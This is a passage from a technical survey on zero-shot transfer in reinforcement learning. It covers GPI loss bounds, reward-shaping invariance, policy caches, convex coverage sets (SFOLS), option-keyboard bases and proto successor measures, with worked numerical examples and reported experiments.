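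The bound for GPI cannot be made much tighter if it uses only the distance between rewards. Suppose an agent in state A can stay or move to B, and from B it can return to A or move on to C, where it remains. Under the target reward, moving on from B and every step in C earn 1, and every other step earns $-1$. The source reward is 0 everywhere, so every policy is optimal for it, and the source policy happens to stay in A and return from B. With $\gamma=0.9$, GPI computes a value of $-10$ for both actions in A, because it evaluates each action as if the agent then followed the source policy, which returns from B. If the agent breaks the tie by staying, it earns $-10$, while the best policy earns $-1+0.9\times10=8$. The loss is 18 and the bound is 20. Slightly lowering the reward for moving to B would remove the tie. Nemecek and Parr (2021), in *Policy Caches with Successor Features*, also judge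 the bound to be close to the best available when only the reward functions are known.

If the features can't express the target, the agent works with a fitted reward $\hat r=\phi\cdot\hat w$ instead. In their 2018 paper, Barreto and colleagues show that the loss on the true target is then at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\lVert r_T-\hat r\rVert_\infty+\min_j\lVert\hat r-r_j\rVert_\infty+\varepsilon\Big).$$

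The last two terms bound GPI's loss on the fitted reward. The first term comes from the same three-part split, with GPI in place of the source policy and $\hat r$ in place of $r_j$, and adding sources doesn't reduce it.

In the two-step example, the target reward favours route ab, but the least-squares fit using action counts gives every action a reward of 1/3. The largest error of the fit is 2/3, and the fitted reward also differs from each source reward by up to 2/3. Because the episode has two undiscounted steps, a factor of 2 replaces $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the bound is $2\times2\times(2/3+2/3)\approx5.3$, although no policy can lose more than 2. The bound is this loose partly because it depends on the largest error, while least squares minimises the average squared error. Weights of 1/2 would lower the largest error to 1/2, but the fitted reward would still rate all four routes equally.

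### Reward changes that alter no policy's rank

The bound can also be very loose when the target and source rewards are equivalent. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, called its potential, and define a new reward

$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

This is potential-based shaping, which designers use to give an agent hints during training. Nemecek and Parr, who credit it to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), use it to guide a simulated robot arm towards its targets. The potential that the agent gains on entering a state cancels when it leaves, so the return changes only by $-\Phi(s_0)$. This change is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

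Suppose one room of a building has potential 100 and all other states have potential 0, with $\gamma=0.9$. Potential-based shaping then adds 90 to the reward for entering the room, subtracts 10 for each step that stays inside, and subtracts 100 for leaving. The largest change in reward is 100, so the standard bound allows a loss of 2,000, but a policy that was optimal before shaping is still optimal and its loss is zero. Doubling every reward also increases the distance between the old and new reward functions without changing which policies are optimal.

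Shaping has no effect because, by the flow equations, a shaping term has the same inner product, $-(1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu(s)\Phi(s)$, with every occupancy measure in the polytope. The term is therefore perpendicular to the difference between any two occupancy measures. Projecting both rewards onto the space spanned by these differences before comparing them removes the effect of shaping, and measuring only the angle between the projections also removes the effect of scale.

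Karwowski and colleagues use this projected angle and prove that it is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They class it as one of the STARC metrics, a family of reward distances that Skalse and colleagues introduced in 2023. A small angle also limits the loss. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the target and source $j$, and let $\rho$ be the length of the projected target reward. Two occupancy measures are at most $\sqrt2$ apart, and two unit vectors at angle $\theta$ are $2\sin(\theta/2)$ apart. Since $\pi_j$ is optimal in its own direction, its loss in expected return on the target is at most

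$$\frac{2\sqrt2\,\rho\,\sin(\theta/2)}{1-\gamma}.$$

This bound is zero for a shaped or rescaled copy of the source reward, but at large angles it can be as uninformative as the standard one. In the two-step example, the target that favours route ab is at 90° to both source rewards, and its largest difference from each is 1. Both distances are therefore the same for the two sources, even though source policy 1 earns 1 on this target and source policy 2 earns 0.

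In 2023, Karwowski and colleagues also tested agents that optimise a reward at some distance from the true one. They drew random pairs of rewards in small environments, trained on blends of the two, and recorded the return on the true reward as training became more thorough. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true return rose at first and then fell. A source policy trained to optimality may therefore do worse on a shifted target than a version from earlier in training.

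### When a source stays exactly optimal

The proof of the standard bound used only one fact about $r_j$, which is that $\pi_j$ is optimal for it. Any other reward for which $\pi_j$ is optimal would serve equally well. These rewards form the set

$$N_j=\{\,r:\ (d^{\pi_j}-d)\cdot r\ge0\ \text{ for every occupancy measure } d\,\}.$$

$N_j$ is the normal cone of the polytope at the corner $d^{\pi_j}$, the set of directions in which no other point of the polytope lies further out. Source $j$ has the highest expected return on the target exactly when $r_T$ lies in $N_j$. The reward can shift by any amount within the cone without causing a loss, but even a small shift across the boundary makes another corner better.

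If $\pi_j$ is optimal for two rewards, it is also optimal for their sum and for any positive multiple of either, so the set is a cone. It also contains every shaped version of each of its members. For targets outside the cone, replacing $r_j$ in the earlier proof with the nearest reward in $N_j$ gives

$$J_T^*-J_T(\pi_j)\ \le\ \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\min_{r\in N_j}\lVert r_T-r\rVert_\infty .$$

This bound is never worse than the standard one and is zero whenever the source policy is optimal for the target. In the two-step example, the target that favours ab is at distance 1/2 from each source's cone, so the bound falls from 4 to 2. Source policy 2 loses 2, so the new bound is exact for it, while source policy 1 loses only 1.

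When the target reward is a weighted count of actions, the cone of weights for which a source policy stays optimal can be wide. Route aa is optimal whenever the weight on $a$ is at least the weight on $b$, and route bb is optimal otherwise, so the two source policies cover every such target. With weights $(5,4)$, the target reward differs from source reward 1 by 4 at every state-action pair. The standard bound allows a loss of 16, but source policy 1 is still optimal.

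An agent with accurate stored values can test for this case. If the source's own action maximizes $Q_T^{\pi_j}(s,a)$ in every state, policy improvement changes nothing and the source is optimal from every state. When the test fails, it doesn't show how much the agent is losing.

### Counting only the mismatch on relevant paths

A change in reward on a route that no good policy takes should not affect the guarantee. Chehade and colleagues therefore replace the largest difference with the localized reward mismatch, the discounted sum of absolute differences along one policy's trajectories:

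$$\Delta_\pi^{(T,j)}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t\,|r_T(s_t,a_t)-r_j(s_t,a_t)|\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\,a_0=a\Big].$$

Their method chooses actions by GPI with an added risk penalty. With the penalty's weight set to zero, the method is ordinary GPI, and their main theorem becomes

$$Q_T^{\pi^*}(s,a)-Q_T^{\text{GPI}}(s,a)\ \le\ \min_j\,\Delta_{\pi^*}^{(T,j)}(s,a).$$

Only mismatch along the target-optimal path would then matter. A three-state example shows that this is false in general. The example and the correction that follows are not in the paper, and they concern its second version.

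Let $\gamma=0.9$, with one source. State $s_0$ has a single action, which leads to $s_1$. In $s_1$, action R ends the episode with a reward of 0.1 under both reward functions, and action L leads to $s_2$. There the agent chooses one of two final actions:

| Action in $s_2$ | Source reward | Target reward |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 |
| y | 2 | 0 |

All other steps give a reward of 0. The source policy takes L and then y, which is optimal for its own reward. Under the target reward, L followed by y is worth 0 and R is worth 0.1, so GPI takes R in $s_1$. Its return from $s_0$ is $0.9\times0.1=0.09$. The best policy takes L and then x, for a return of $0.9^2\times1=0.81$. GPI therefore loses 0.72, but the two rewards agree at every step of the optimal path, so the mismatch there is 0 and the theorem bounds the loss by 0.

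The source policy takes the wrong path because the source reward gives 2 for y, which lies on that path. The paper's proof does not account for this because it bounds the difference between two optimal values by the smaller of two mismatches, while its argument supports only the larger as a bound. In the example, the optimal values are 0.81 for the target reward and 1.62 for the source reward, so they differ by 0.81, but the smaller mismatch is 0.

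The three-part split from the start of this section gives a correct version. Its first part compares the two rewards along the target-optimal path, and its third part compares them along the source's path. Using the mismatch on each path in place of the worst case gives

$$Q_T^{\pi^*}(s,a)-Q_T^{\text{GPI}}(s,a)\ \le\ \min_j\Big[\Delta_{\pi^*}^{(T,j)}(s,a)+\Delta_{\pi_j}^{(T,j)}(s,a)\Big].$$

In the example, the mismatch on the source's path is $0.9^2\times2=1.62$, so the repaired bound is 1.62, which covers the actual loss of 0.72. Since each mismatch is at most $\delta_j/(1-\gamma)$, the repaired bound is never looser than the standard one. It is often much tighter, because reward changes that lie on neither path don't affect it.

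The mismatch on the source's path would not be enough by itself to bound the loss either. If the target has a large reward somewhere the source never goes, this mismatch is 0 but the loss may be large.

The paper's successor-feature version has a similar gap because it omits the factor 2 and bounds the loss by $\phi_{\max}\lVert w_T-w_j\rVert/(1-\gamma)$. In the earlier example with states A, B and C, let the target reward be the only feature, so the source weight is 0 and the target weight is 1. The bound is then 10. The paper measures the loss after a fixed first action, and if that action is to stay in A, GPI loses $0.9\times18=16.2$, which exceeds the bound.

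In practice, the repaired bound is more useful for explaining a loss than for predicting one. The agent can compute the mismatch on its sources' paths, but the other term depends on the target-optimal policy, which the agent doesn't have. The agent could bound that term by the largest mismatch any policy could collect, but finding this maximum would mean solving a new MDP with reward $|r_T-r_j|$, which is no easier than solving the target task.

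The agent can avoid this by bounding the optimal value from above with numbers it already has. For any source $j$, the first two parts of the split give

$$V_T^{\pi^*}(s)\ \le\ V_j^{\pi_j}(s)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\max_{s',a'}\big[r_T(s',a')-r_j(s',a')\big].$$

In the three-state example, the target reward never exceeds the source reward, so the optimal value from $s_0$ on the target can't exceed the source optimum of 1.62. The value of the GPI policy on the target is at least that of each source policy, which gives a lower limit. The difference between these two limits bounds the loss, and the agent can compute it without the target-optimal policy.

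### Targets that combine the source rewards

These limits get much closer together if the target is a weighted sum of the source rewards,

$$r_T=\sum_i\alpha_i r_i,\qquad \alpha_i\ge0.$$

When the weights add up to 1, this is a convex combination, and it is tempting to assume that mixing the source policies with the same weights will then work well. Suppose the agent ends each episode in one of three cells, with these rewards:

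| | Cell A | Cell B | Cell C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source reward 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Source reward 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Even combination | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Source policy 1 goes to A and source policy 2 goes to B. When the new reward weights the two source rewards equally, each policy earns 0.5, and so does every mixture of them. The best cell is C, which gives a reward of 0.8 but was second best under both source rewards. The best behaviour for a combined reward can therefore be one that neither source policy has learned. GPI reaches C if a single action leads there, but it also earns only 0.5 if C is several steps away and both source policies would turn back after the first step.

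The combination does, however, provide an upper limit on the optimal value. Any one policy's value on the target is the weighted sum of its values on the source rewards, and on source reward $i$ no policy can beat $\pi_i$. Together with the sources' own returns on the target, this gives

$$\max_iV_T^{\pi_i}(s)\ \le\ V_T^{\pi^*}(s)\ \le\ \sum_i\alpha_i V_i^{\pi_i}(s).$$

For the three cells, the lower limit is 0.5 and the upper limit is the average of the two source optima, which is 1. The true optimum of 0.8 lies between them. The upper limit is exact if one policy is optimal for every source reward with a positive weight. Here no cell is best for both source rewards, so the limit is above the true optimum.

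Nemecek and Parr prove these inequalities with extra terms for errors in the stored values. The weights must be nonnegative, with at least one positive, but they don't have to add up to 1. Unlike the standard bound, their result has no factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, because it uses the sources' actual values instead of assuming the worst at every step. It assumes each source is optimal for its own reward. If training stopped early and left source $i$ short of its optimum by 0.2, the computed upper limit could be too low by $0.2\,\alpha_i$. The error terms don't cover this, since they account only for inaccurate values of the stored policy.

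### Deciding whether to train a new policy

Nemecek and Parr use the two limits to manage what they call a policy cache, a library that grows only when it has to. When a new target arrives, the agent proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the lower limit from the stored policies' values on the target.
2. Find the non-negative weights that reproduce the target's reward weights and give the smallest upper limit. This is a linear program with one unknown per stored policy.
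3. Divide the gap between the limits by the size of the lower limit.
4. If the result exceeds a chosen threshold, train a policy for the target and store it. Otherwise use the library as it is.

For the three cells, the ratio on the even combination is $(1-0.5)/0.5$, or 100%, so with a threshold of 10% the agent learns a new policy, which goes to C. That policy also helps with later targets, such as one that gives weight 0.75 to source reward 1 and 0.25 to source reward 2. With only the two original sources, the lower limit for this target is 0.75 and the upper limit is 1. With the third policy, the agent can also write the target as half source reward 1 and half the even combination. The upper limit then falls to $0.5\times1+0.5\times0.8=0.9$ and the lower limit rises to 0.8, which cuts the ratio from 33% to 12.5%. The best cell is again C, so the library is already optimal for this target,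 but the agent can't tell that from the limits.

Adding 1 to every reward in the three-cell example changes no decision, but it raises the limits on the even combination to 1.5 and 2 and lowers the ratio from 100% to 33%. The threshold is therefore not a universal standard of quality, and an operator who cares about absolute loss should set it on the gap itself.

Nemecek and Parr tested the rule in three simulated environments in 2021. The first was a grid world with 12 base tasks, each rewarding one object, and 1,573 further tasks that combined two to five of the base tasks with equal weight. With a threshold of 10%, the agent avoided training a new policy about two thirds of the time. In a second grid world, where different terrains carried different penalties, a threshold of 1% reduced the number of stored policies by about a third. The standard bound was very loose in the first grid world,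 where its upper limit exceeded the new upper limit by far more than the gap between the new upper and lower limits.

On the robot arm, the upper limit rose noticeably as the threshold was relaxed, but the lower limit hardly moved. The early policies were already close to optimal, but the team found this out only after training the others. The rule can therefore lead to training that brings almost no improvement. It also did not account for errors in the stored values, although the theorem does.

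Barreto and colleagues had earlier suggested a rule that takes less computation, which is to store a new policy only if its reward weights are far enough from those already in the library. That rule ignores policy values, so it would require training a new policy for a target such as $(5,4)$ in the two-step example, even though a stored policy is already optimal for that target.

### Correcting estimates for unfamiliar targets

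Non-negative weights exclude many natural targets. If each source learned to collect one type of object, a target that penalises an object lies outside the range of the previous result. In 2022, Kim, Park and Kim, in *Constrained GPI for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the upper limit to weights of either sign. For a negative weight, the highest target value comes from doing as badly as possible on that source reward. Let $C_i$ be a number that no policy's value on source reward $i$ can fall below, such as the smallest reward divided by $1-\gamma$. With exact values, the upper limit for an action is

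$$U(s,a)=\sum_i\max\big\{\alpha_iQ_i^{\pi_i}(s,a),\ \alpha_iC_i\big\}.$$

The upper limit uses the source's optimal value when its weight is positive and $C_i$ when its weight is negative. Suppose the target is source reward 1 minus source reward 2, so the three cells give rewards of 1, −1 and 0. Over the whole episode, the upper limit is $1-0=1$, which source policy 1 achieves. If the target is instead minus the sum of both source rewards, the cells give −1, −1 and −1.6. The upper limit is then 0, but the best return is −1, because no cell has the lowest reward under both source rewards. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that in long tasks, dividing the smallest reward by $1-\gamma$ can make $C_i$ so low that the limit has no effect.

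Constrained GPI uses the limits to correct a neural network that takes reward weights as input and predicts the successor features of a policy suited to them. Such a network can be badly wrong for weights unlike those in its training. Constrained GPI lowers any value estimate above the upper limit to that limit, raises any estimate below the lower limit to that limit, and then takes the action with the highest corrected value. If the limits are correct, the true optimal value lies between them, so this step never moves an estimate further from it. The agent can still do worse than the best source policy, because an overestimate that stays under the upper limit is not corrected.

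Constrained GPI doesn't help an agent that only has a library of source policies. The agent's estimates are the source policies' own values on the target, which already lie between the limits, so constrained GPI chooses the same actions as GPI. It helps when a network generates policies beyond those in the library.

Kim and colleagues tested constrained GPI on an $11\times11$ grid with 20 objects. Each training task rewarded one class of object, and the target tasks gave every class a reward of 1 or −1. With two classes, the upper limit changed 43% of the highest action values, and the two limits together changed 22% of the actions the agent took. With four classes, the figures were 47% and 21%. Constrained GPI scored higher than GPI with the same networks in both settings. It also did better in a three-dimensional room where the agent had to reach goals in the right half after training only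 on goals in the left half.

### Ruling out actions before training

The limits can also rule out an action, because an action whose upper limit is below another action's lower limit in the same state can't be optimal. Vora and Zhang (2026), in *Provably Efficient Reward Transfer in Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Markov Decision Processes*, use this idea in a method called Q-Manipulation. The method requires the target reward to be a known function of the source rewards, though not necessarily a weighted sum. In an example from the 2025 version of the paper, an agent has learned to collect dollars in one task and euros in another, and then receives a target that rewards both.

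The method combines the best and worst outcomes under each source reward into upper and lower bounds on the target's optimal action values. It then tightens the bounds repeatedly, much as value iteration improves its estimates. Each round computes new bounds for the current state from those at the next states, so the method needs some knowledge of the transitions, which the paper calls a lite-model. The agent may receive this model or learn it.

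The three-state counterexample shows why the repetition matters. In $s_1$, action R is worth exactly 0.1. If the agent judges L only by the source's behaviour, the lower limit for L is 0, so the agent cannot rule out either action. In $s_2$, x is worth exactly 1 and y exactly 0, because both end the episode. Carrying these values back one step raises the lower limit for L to $0.9\times1=0.9$. This is above R's value of 0.1, so the agent can discard R, the action that GPI would take.

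Vora and Zhang prove that, with finitely many states and actions and an accurate lite-model, discarding actions in this way never removes the optimal policy. They also prove that it reduces the experience needed to learn the target. The agent normally still needs some training after Q-Manipulation, so the method doesn't fully solve the problem of acting immediately on a new reward. If only one action remains in every state, as it does here, the agent has the optimal policy for the target without any training.

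## Choosing source policies that cover every target reward

The bounds in the previous section take the library as given, so the guarantee depends on how close the target happens to lie to a source reward. A designer who chooses the source tasks in advance can aim for a guarantee that covers every target in some range. For the least favourable target in that range, the standard bound becomes

$$\frac{2\,\phi_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\ \max_{w}\min_j\lVert w-w_j\rVert .$$

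With finitely many source policies and a continuous range of targets, this bound can't be zero. The actual loss can still be zero, because each policy is optimal for a cone of rewards, so the designer needs only one policy for each cone.

### Convex coverage sets

A policy's feature expectations, written $\psi^\pi$ without a state or action, give its expected return on reward weights $w$ as $\psi^\pi\cdot w$. Each policy is a point in $k$-dimensional space, with one dimension per feature. In a finite MDP these points form the projected occupancy polytope and, as before, for any $w$ some corner lies furthest in the direction of $w$.

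A library with one policy at every corner therefore contains an optimal policy for every reward that is linear in the features. Such a library is a convex coverage set. It can be finite because every corner has a deterministic policy, and a finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies.

With a complete set, GPI is optimal, but so is following the best stored policy for the whole episode. GPI is more useful when the set is incomplete. If the best stored policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum for every $w$, GPI is too, and it may do much better.

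*Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* considers only weights that are non-negative and add up to 1, so its sets need only the corners that lie furthest in one of those directions. A target that penalises a feature may fall outside this range. The paper presents this as no real restriction because rescaling a reward doesn't change its optimal policies, but rescaling can't make a negative weight positive. The designer can include such targets by adding the negative of each feature as a new feature, which doubles $k$.

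One-hot state features avoid this problem. Their discounted totals always add up to the same number, so adding a constant to every weight makes all weights non-negative without changing the ranking of policies. A convex coverage set for these features has a policy at every corner of the state-occupancy polytope and covers every reward that depends only on the state.

### Building the set with SFOLS

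The paper's algorithm, SFOLS (successor features optimistic linear support), finds the policies one at a time. Let $v(w)=\max_i\psi^{\pi_i}\cdot w$ be the value of the best stored policy on weights $w$, and let $v^*(w)$ be the optimal value.

1. Start with an empty library and a queue of weight vectors. The first entries each put all the weight on one feature, and they have top priority.
2. Take the weights with the highest priority, train an optimal policy for them and compute its feature totals.
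3. If the library already contains those totals, return to step 2. Otherwise add the policy, and remove from the queue any weights on which it beats the older policies.
4. Find the new corner weights, which are the points where $v(w)$ changes slope as the weights vary.
5. For each corner weight, estimate optimistically how much a new policy could gain there. Add it to the queue with that estimate as its priority.
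6. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty.

It is enough to check the corner weights, because the library's largest loss over all targets occurs at one of them. Each stored policy's value is linear in $w$, so the graph of $v$ consists of flat pieces. The optimal value $v^*$ is also a maximum of linear functions and is therefore convex. Over any one flat piece, $v$ is linear, so $v^*-v$ is convex. A convex function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, so if the loss is zero at every corner weight, it is zero everywhere.

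The optimistic estimate comes from a linear program,

$$\bar v(w)=\max_\psi\ \psi\cdot w\quad\text{subject to}\quad \psi\cdot w'\le v^*(w')\ \text{ for every } w' \text{ already trained on}.$$

Here $\psi$ can be any vector, even one that no policy achieves. The priority of $w$ is $\bar v(w)-v(w)$. This program is the dual of the one Nemecek and Parr use for their policy cache, so the two give the same upper limit. A poor estimate changes only the order in which SFOLS trains policies. The designer can stop early, once no priority exceeds some $\varepsilon$, and the best stored policy is then within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum on every target in the range.

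### An example with two features and three policies

Suppose a warehouse robot can visit one of three rooms, each at the end of its own corridor. It picks up items one at a time, and the two features count items of type 1 and type 2. There is no discounting. If the robot enters a corridor and turns back, it loses enough time to miss one item.

| Policy | Feature totals | Value with weight $x$ on type 1 and $1-x$ on type 2 |
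|---|---|---|
| Go to room 1 | (8, 0) | $8x$ |
| Go to room 2 | (0, 8) | $8(1-x)$ |
| Go to room 3 | (6, 6) | $6$ |

SFOLS first trains on $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which gives the policies for rooms 1 and 2. Their values cross where $8x=8(1-x)$, so the only corner weight is $x=0.5$, where both policies are worth 4. This weight is halfway between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, where the best value is 8, so the optimistic estimate is also 8 and the priority is $8-4=4$.

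Training on $(0.5,0.5)$ yields the policy for room 3, worth 6. The new corner weights solve $8x=6$ and $8(1-x)=6$, which gives $x=0.75$ and $x=0.25$. The best stored value at each is 6. The weights $(0.25,0.75)$ lie halfway between $(0,1)$, with an optimum of 8, and $(0.5,0.5)$, with an optimum of 6, so the estimate is 7 and the priority is $7-6=1$. The same holds at $x=0.75$. Training at both points finds nothing better than 6, and the queue is then empty.

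The algorithm made five training runs to find three policies, and the last two only confirmed that the set was complete. In general, the number of runs grows with the number of policies in the set plus the number of corner weights.

GPI could not have made up for the lack of the third policy here. With only the policies for rooms 1 and 2, GPI would treat entering corridor 3 as a detour, because both policies would turn back and miss an item. With equal weights, it would value corridor 3 at 3.5 and each of the other two corridors at 4, so it would earn 4 instead of 6.

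### Assumptions, size and early results

The guarantee requires the target reward to be linear in the features. For any other target, the fitting error described in the previous section remains. The guarantee also requires step 2 to find an optimal policy, but if training always comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, the finished set does too. Coverage concerns only expected return, so the set may lack a policy that would be preferable when risk matters.

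The main practical obstacle is the number of policies needed. Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* that this number often grows exponentially with the number of features. Suppose a building contains $n$ types of object, each with a positive or negative weight, and an agent has time to collect every object but can avoid any of them. The best policy collects exactly the types with positive weights, so a complete set needs $2^n$ policies, or 1,024 for ten types.

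The 2022 experiments with SFOLS suggest that an agent using GPI may not need the whole convex coverage set. In Deep Sea Treasure, a $10\times11$ grid where a submarine trades the value of a treasure against time, GPI could already reproduce every policy in the set after SFOLS had trained three policies. On a simulated robot arm with four features, SFOLS solved the test tasks after five policies. The worst-case method of Zahavy and colleagues and a random choice of training tasks had not matched it after three times as many. In the four-room environment, the worst-case method did better over the first five iterations but then stopped improving. All these scores are averages over random targets, and the worst-case method doesn't try to maximise that average.

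### One policy for each feature

In *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates*, Alver and Precup look for a library with only as many policies as features. They argue that making GPI optimal for every target is impractical because the library would need a policy for each of infinitely many weight vectors. This overstates the difficulty in a finite MDP, where a convex coverage set is finite, but the set's exponential growth is still a good reason to look for a smaller library.

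The method applies to features that the agent can collect independently. Each feature is either 0 or a fixed positive amount, all are 0 on the first step, and the agent can collect any one feature without collecting the others. The designer trains policy $i$ with a positive weight on feature $i$ and negative weights on the rest, so the policy collects only one type of object. On a new target reward, the agent uses GPI to collect the types with positive weights. Once it has collected one type, the value of that type's policy drops to zero and GPI switches to another policy. For ten types of object, the designer trains ten policies instead of 1,024.

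Alver and Precup prove that these policies give the highest total reward on every target if transitions are deterministic and rewards are not discounted. Random transitions could push the agent into an object it was trying to avoid. Without discounting, total reward does not depend on how long the agent takes. This library performed poorly in the 2022 four-room experiments, where rewards were discounted, and the SFOLS paper gives discounting as the likely reason.

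The theorem also holds only if collecting one type of item leaves the other types within reach, an assumption missing from its statement. The warehouse meets all the listed assumptions but not this one. Its two independent policies go to rooms 1 and 2, and with equal weights GPI earns 4, while going to room 3 would earn 6. The missing assumption was less of a problem in Alver and Precup's test environment, a $10\times10$ grid where objects stay in place until the agent picks them up.

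### The option keyboard basis

GPI uses the target weights in every state. The option keyboard, a method from 2019, lets the weights change from state to state:

$$\pi(s)\in\arg\max_a\max_i\ \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)\cdot\omega(s,w_T).$$

The function $\omega$ is a trained meta-policy that takes the state and the target weights $w_T$ and returns the weights for GPI to use in that state. If it always returns $w_T$, the rule is ordinary GPI.

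In the two-step example, no fixed weights on the two action counts single out route ab. But if $\omega$ returns $(1,0)$ in $s_0$ and $(0,1)$ in $s_A$, the agent plays $a$ and then $b$, and earns the full reward of 2 on the target that favours this route. The successor features of source policy 1 alone are enough for this.

Alegre and colleagues use the keyboard to shrink the library. Their algorithm, OKB, starts with a single policy trained on equal weights and then repeats the following steps:

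1. Train $\omega$ on the corner weights of the policies that the keyboard currently produces, until no new corner weights appear.
2. For each corner weight of the source policies and of the keyboard's policies, check whether the keyboard can act optimally. If some action would earn more than the keyboard's choice even after $\omega$ has fully trained, the keyboard cannot express that action.
3. If any corner weight fails the check, train a new source policy for one that does, drop any source policies that have become redundant, and return to step 1. Otherwise stop.

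The finished library has no more policies than the convex coverage set, and the keyboard is optimal for every linear target in the range. The proof assumes that training always finds an optimal source policy, and that it finds an optimal $\omega$ whenever one exists. If $\omega$ has not finished training, the check can fail for that reason alone and lead to an unnecessary new policy. With an imperfect $\omega$, the keyboard can also do worse than GPI, because it is guaranteed to do at least as well only with the best $\omega$.

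The library can't be made smaller when policies for different targets must follow entirely separate corridors. In the warehouse, the policies for rooms 1 and 2 would both leave corridor 3, so no weights make that corridor the clear choice, and the library needs all three policies. More generally, the keyboard can't single out an action whose successor features are an average of those available through other actions, because no weights give an average a higher value than all of the things being averaged. Alegre and colleagues use a four-action example to prove that this limit remains even with a complete convex coverage set when the true reward weights vary by state.

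In experiments on Minecart, a mining task with three features, OKB came close to optimal with two or three source policies, while SFOLS needed more. OKB spent only half its interactions on training source policies and the other half on training $\omega$. On a task where a robot arm moves a block, OKB's lead over SFOLS grew as the number of features rose from 2 to 8, but its lead over a version of OKB that chose training tasks at random shrank.

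The team also tested a reward that the features could not express, where the agent had to collect all items of one type before touching the other. The agent learned this task faster with OKB than with Alver and Precup's library, and an agent that learned from scratch failed. But both libraries required training a new meta-policy for the task, so the result is evidence of faster learning, not of transfer without training.

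### A basis for all occupancy measures

A designer can also store a description of everything the environment allows, with no finite list of policies. Agarwal, Sikchi and colleagues (2024), in *Proto Successor Measure*, start from the flow equations, whose solutions form a flat surface. Every occupancy measure can be written as

$$d=d_0+\sum_{i=1}^{m}y_i\,u_i ,\qquad d\ge0,$$

where the vectors $d_0$ and $u_i$ depend on the dynamics and the starting distribution but not on the policy or the reward. The numbers $y_i$ are the policy's coordinates. When a target arrives, the agent searches for the coordinates that maximise $d\cdot r_T$ while keeping every entry of $d$ non-negative. Unlike a mixture, this search covers the whole occupancy polytope, including policies that the agent has never trained.

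A two-state example, adapted from the paper with the vector entries corrected, shows the idea. In each state the agent can stay or move to the other state. It starts in $s_0$, and $\gamma=0.9$. Let $y_0$ and $y_1$ be the shares of time it spends staying in $s_0$ and in $s_1$. The flow equations then fix the remaining two entries:

$$d(s_0,\text{move})=\frac{1-y_0-0.9\,y_1}{1.9},\qquad d(s_1,\text{move})=\frac{0.9-0.9\,y_0-y_1}{1.9}.$$

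Since no entry can be negative, $(y_0,y_1)$ must lie in the triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,0.9)$. The corners correspond, in order, to always moving, staying in $s_0$, and moving once then staying in $s_1$. For a target that rewards time in $s_0$, the best corner is $(1,0)$.

An exact basis needs $|S|(|A|-1)$ vectors, so larger problems require an approximation. Agarwal and colleagues train neural networks on recorded transitions without rewards. The networks represent a version of the basis that takes the starting state and action as inputs, so it doesn't depend on the starting distribution. The method generates random deterministic policies and adjusts the basis until it can reproduce where each policy leads. This stage only evaluates given policies and never maximises over actions, so it avoids the overestimates that maximising can cause.

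With this approach, the agent must solve an optimisation problem at deployment to find the coordinates. If actions are continuous, it must also train a network to choose actions, although it needs no new experience. Di Ventura and colleagues note that the method replaces the non-negativity constraint with a penalty, so a solution may contain negative entries that no policy could produce. The approximate basis may also leave out behaviour that a target needs, and Agarwal and colleagues say it is unclear how large the basis should be.

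In their 2024 experiments, they used 128 basis dimensions and compared average returns over four tasks in each of four simulated environments:

| Environment | Proto successor measures | Best of three other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | 689.07 | 594.67 |
| Cheetah | 626.01 | 586.31 |
| Quadruped | 618.74 | 601.22 |
| Point mass | 514.09 | 501.23 |

Scores differed greatly between targets, which the averages don't show. In the point-mass environment, the method scored 831 when the goal was the top left corner and 43 when it was the bottom right. The paper leaves the effect of data coverage to future work.

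### When the library's data miss a transition

In *LEVER*, Vitenko, Ibrahim and Amer-Yahia (2026) study an agent that can neither train new source policies nor collect more data. It receives a task in ordinary language, such as finding the exit quickly and collecting gold. A language model splits the task into subtasks, and a search over descriptions of the stored policies retrieves candidates for each subtask. A trained predictor then ranks the candidates by estimated return, using summaries of their behaviour based on successor features.

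LEVER combines policies by adding their action values, each measured on the policy's own reward, but only for state-action pairs that appear in the records of every selected policy. If the records in the two-step example held only each source's own route, the two sources would share no pairs and LEVER would have nothing to combine. Adding another policy can shrink the set of shared pairs but cannot enlarge it.

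When $\gamma=0$, an action's value is its immediate reward, so adding values is exact on the shared pairs. With a longer horizon, each value depends on following a different policy after the next action. The sum is Nemecek and Parr's upper limit, which may be higher than any policy can achieve. In the two-step example, a reward of 1 for every action makes every route worth 2, but adding the two sources' values gives 3 for either first action.

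Vitenko and colleagues tested LEVER on $8\times8$ and $16\times16$ grids with goals such as reaching an exit, collecting gold and avoiding hazards. At $\gamma=0$, LEVER's returns were close to those of policies trained from scratch, and sometimes higher, with much less computation. But those policies also used $\gamma=0$, so the comparison doesn't show that LEVER can plan for delayed rewards. LEVER performed worse when the source policies were trained at $\gamma=0.99$.

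Choosing one policy per subtask was fastest, but the result depended heavily on the predictor's ranking. Keeping the top three per subtask gave most of the available gain. Trying every combination often took longer than training a new policy.

For neural-network policies, LEVER uses a rule that the paper describes as GPI, but the rule evaluates each stored policy on that policy's own training reward instead of the target reward. The GPI theorem therefore doesn't apply, and a policy trained on larger rewards can dominate the choice even if it is useless for the new task.

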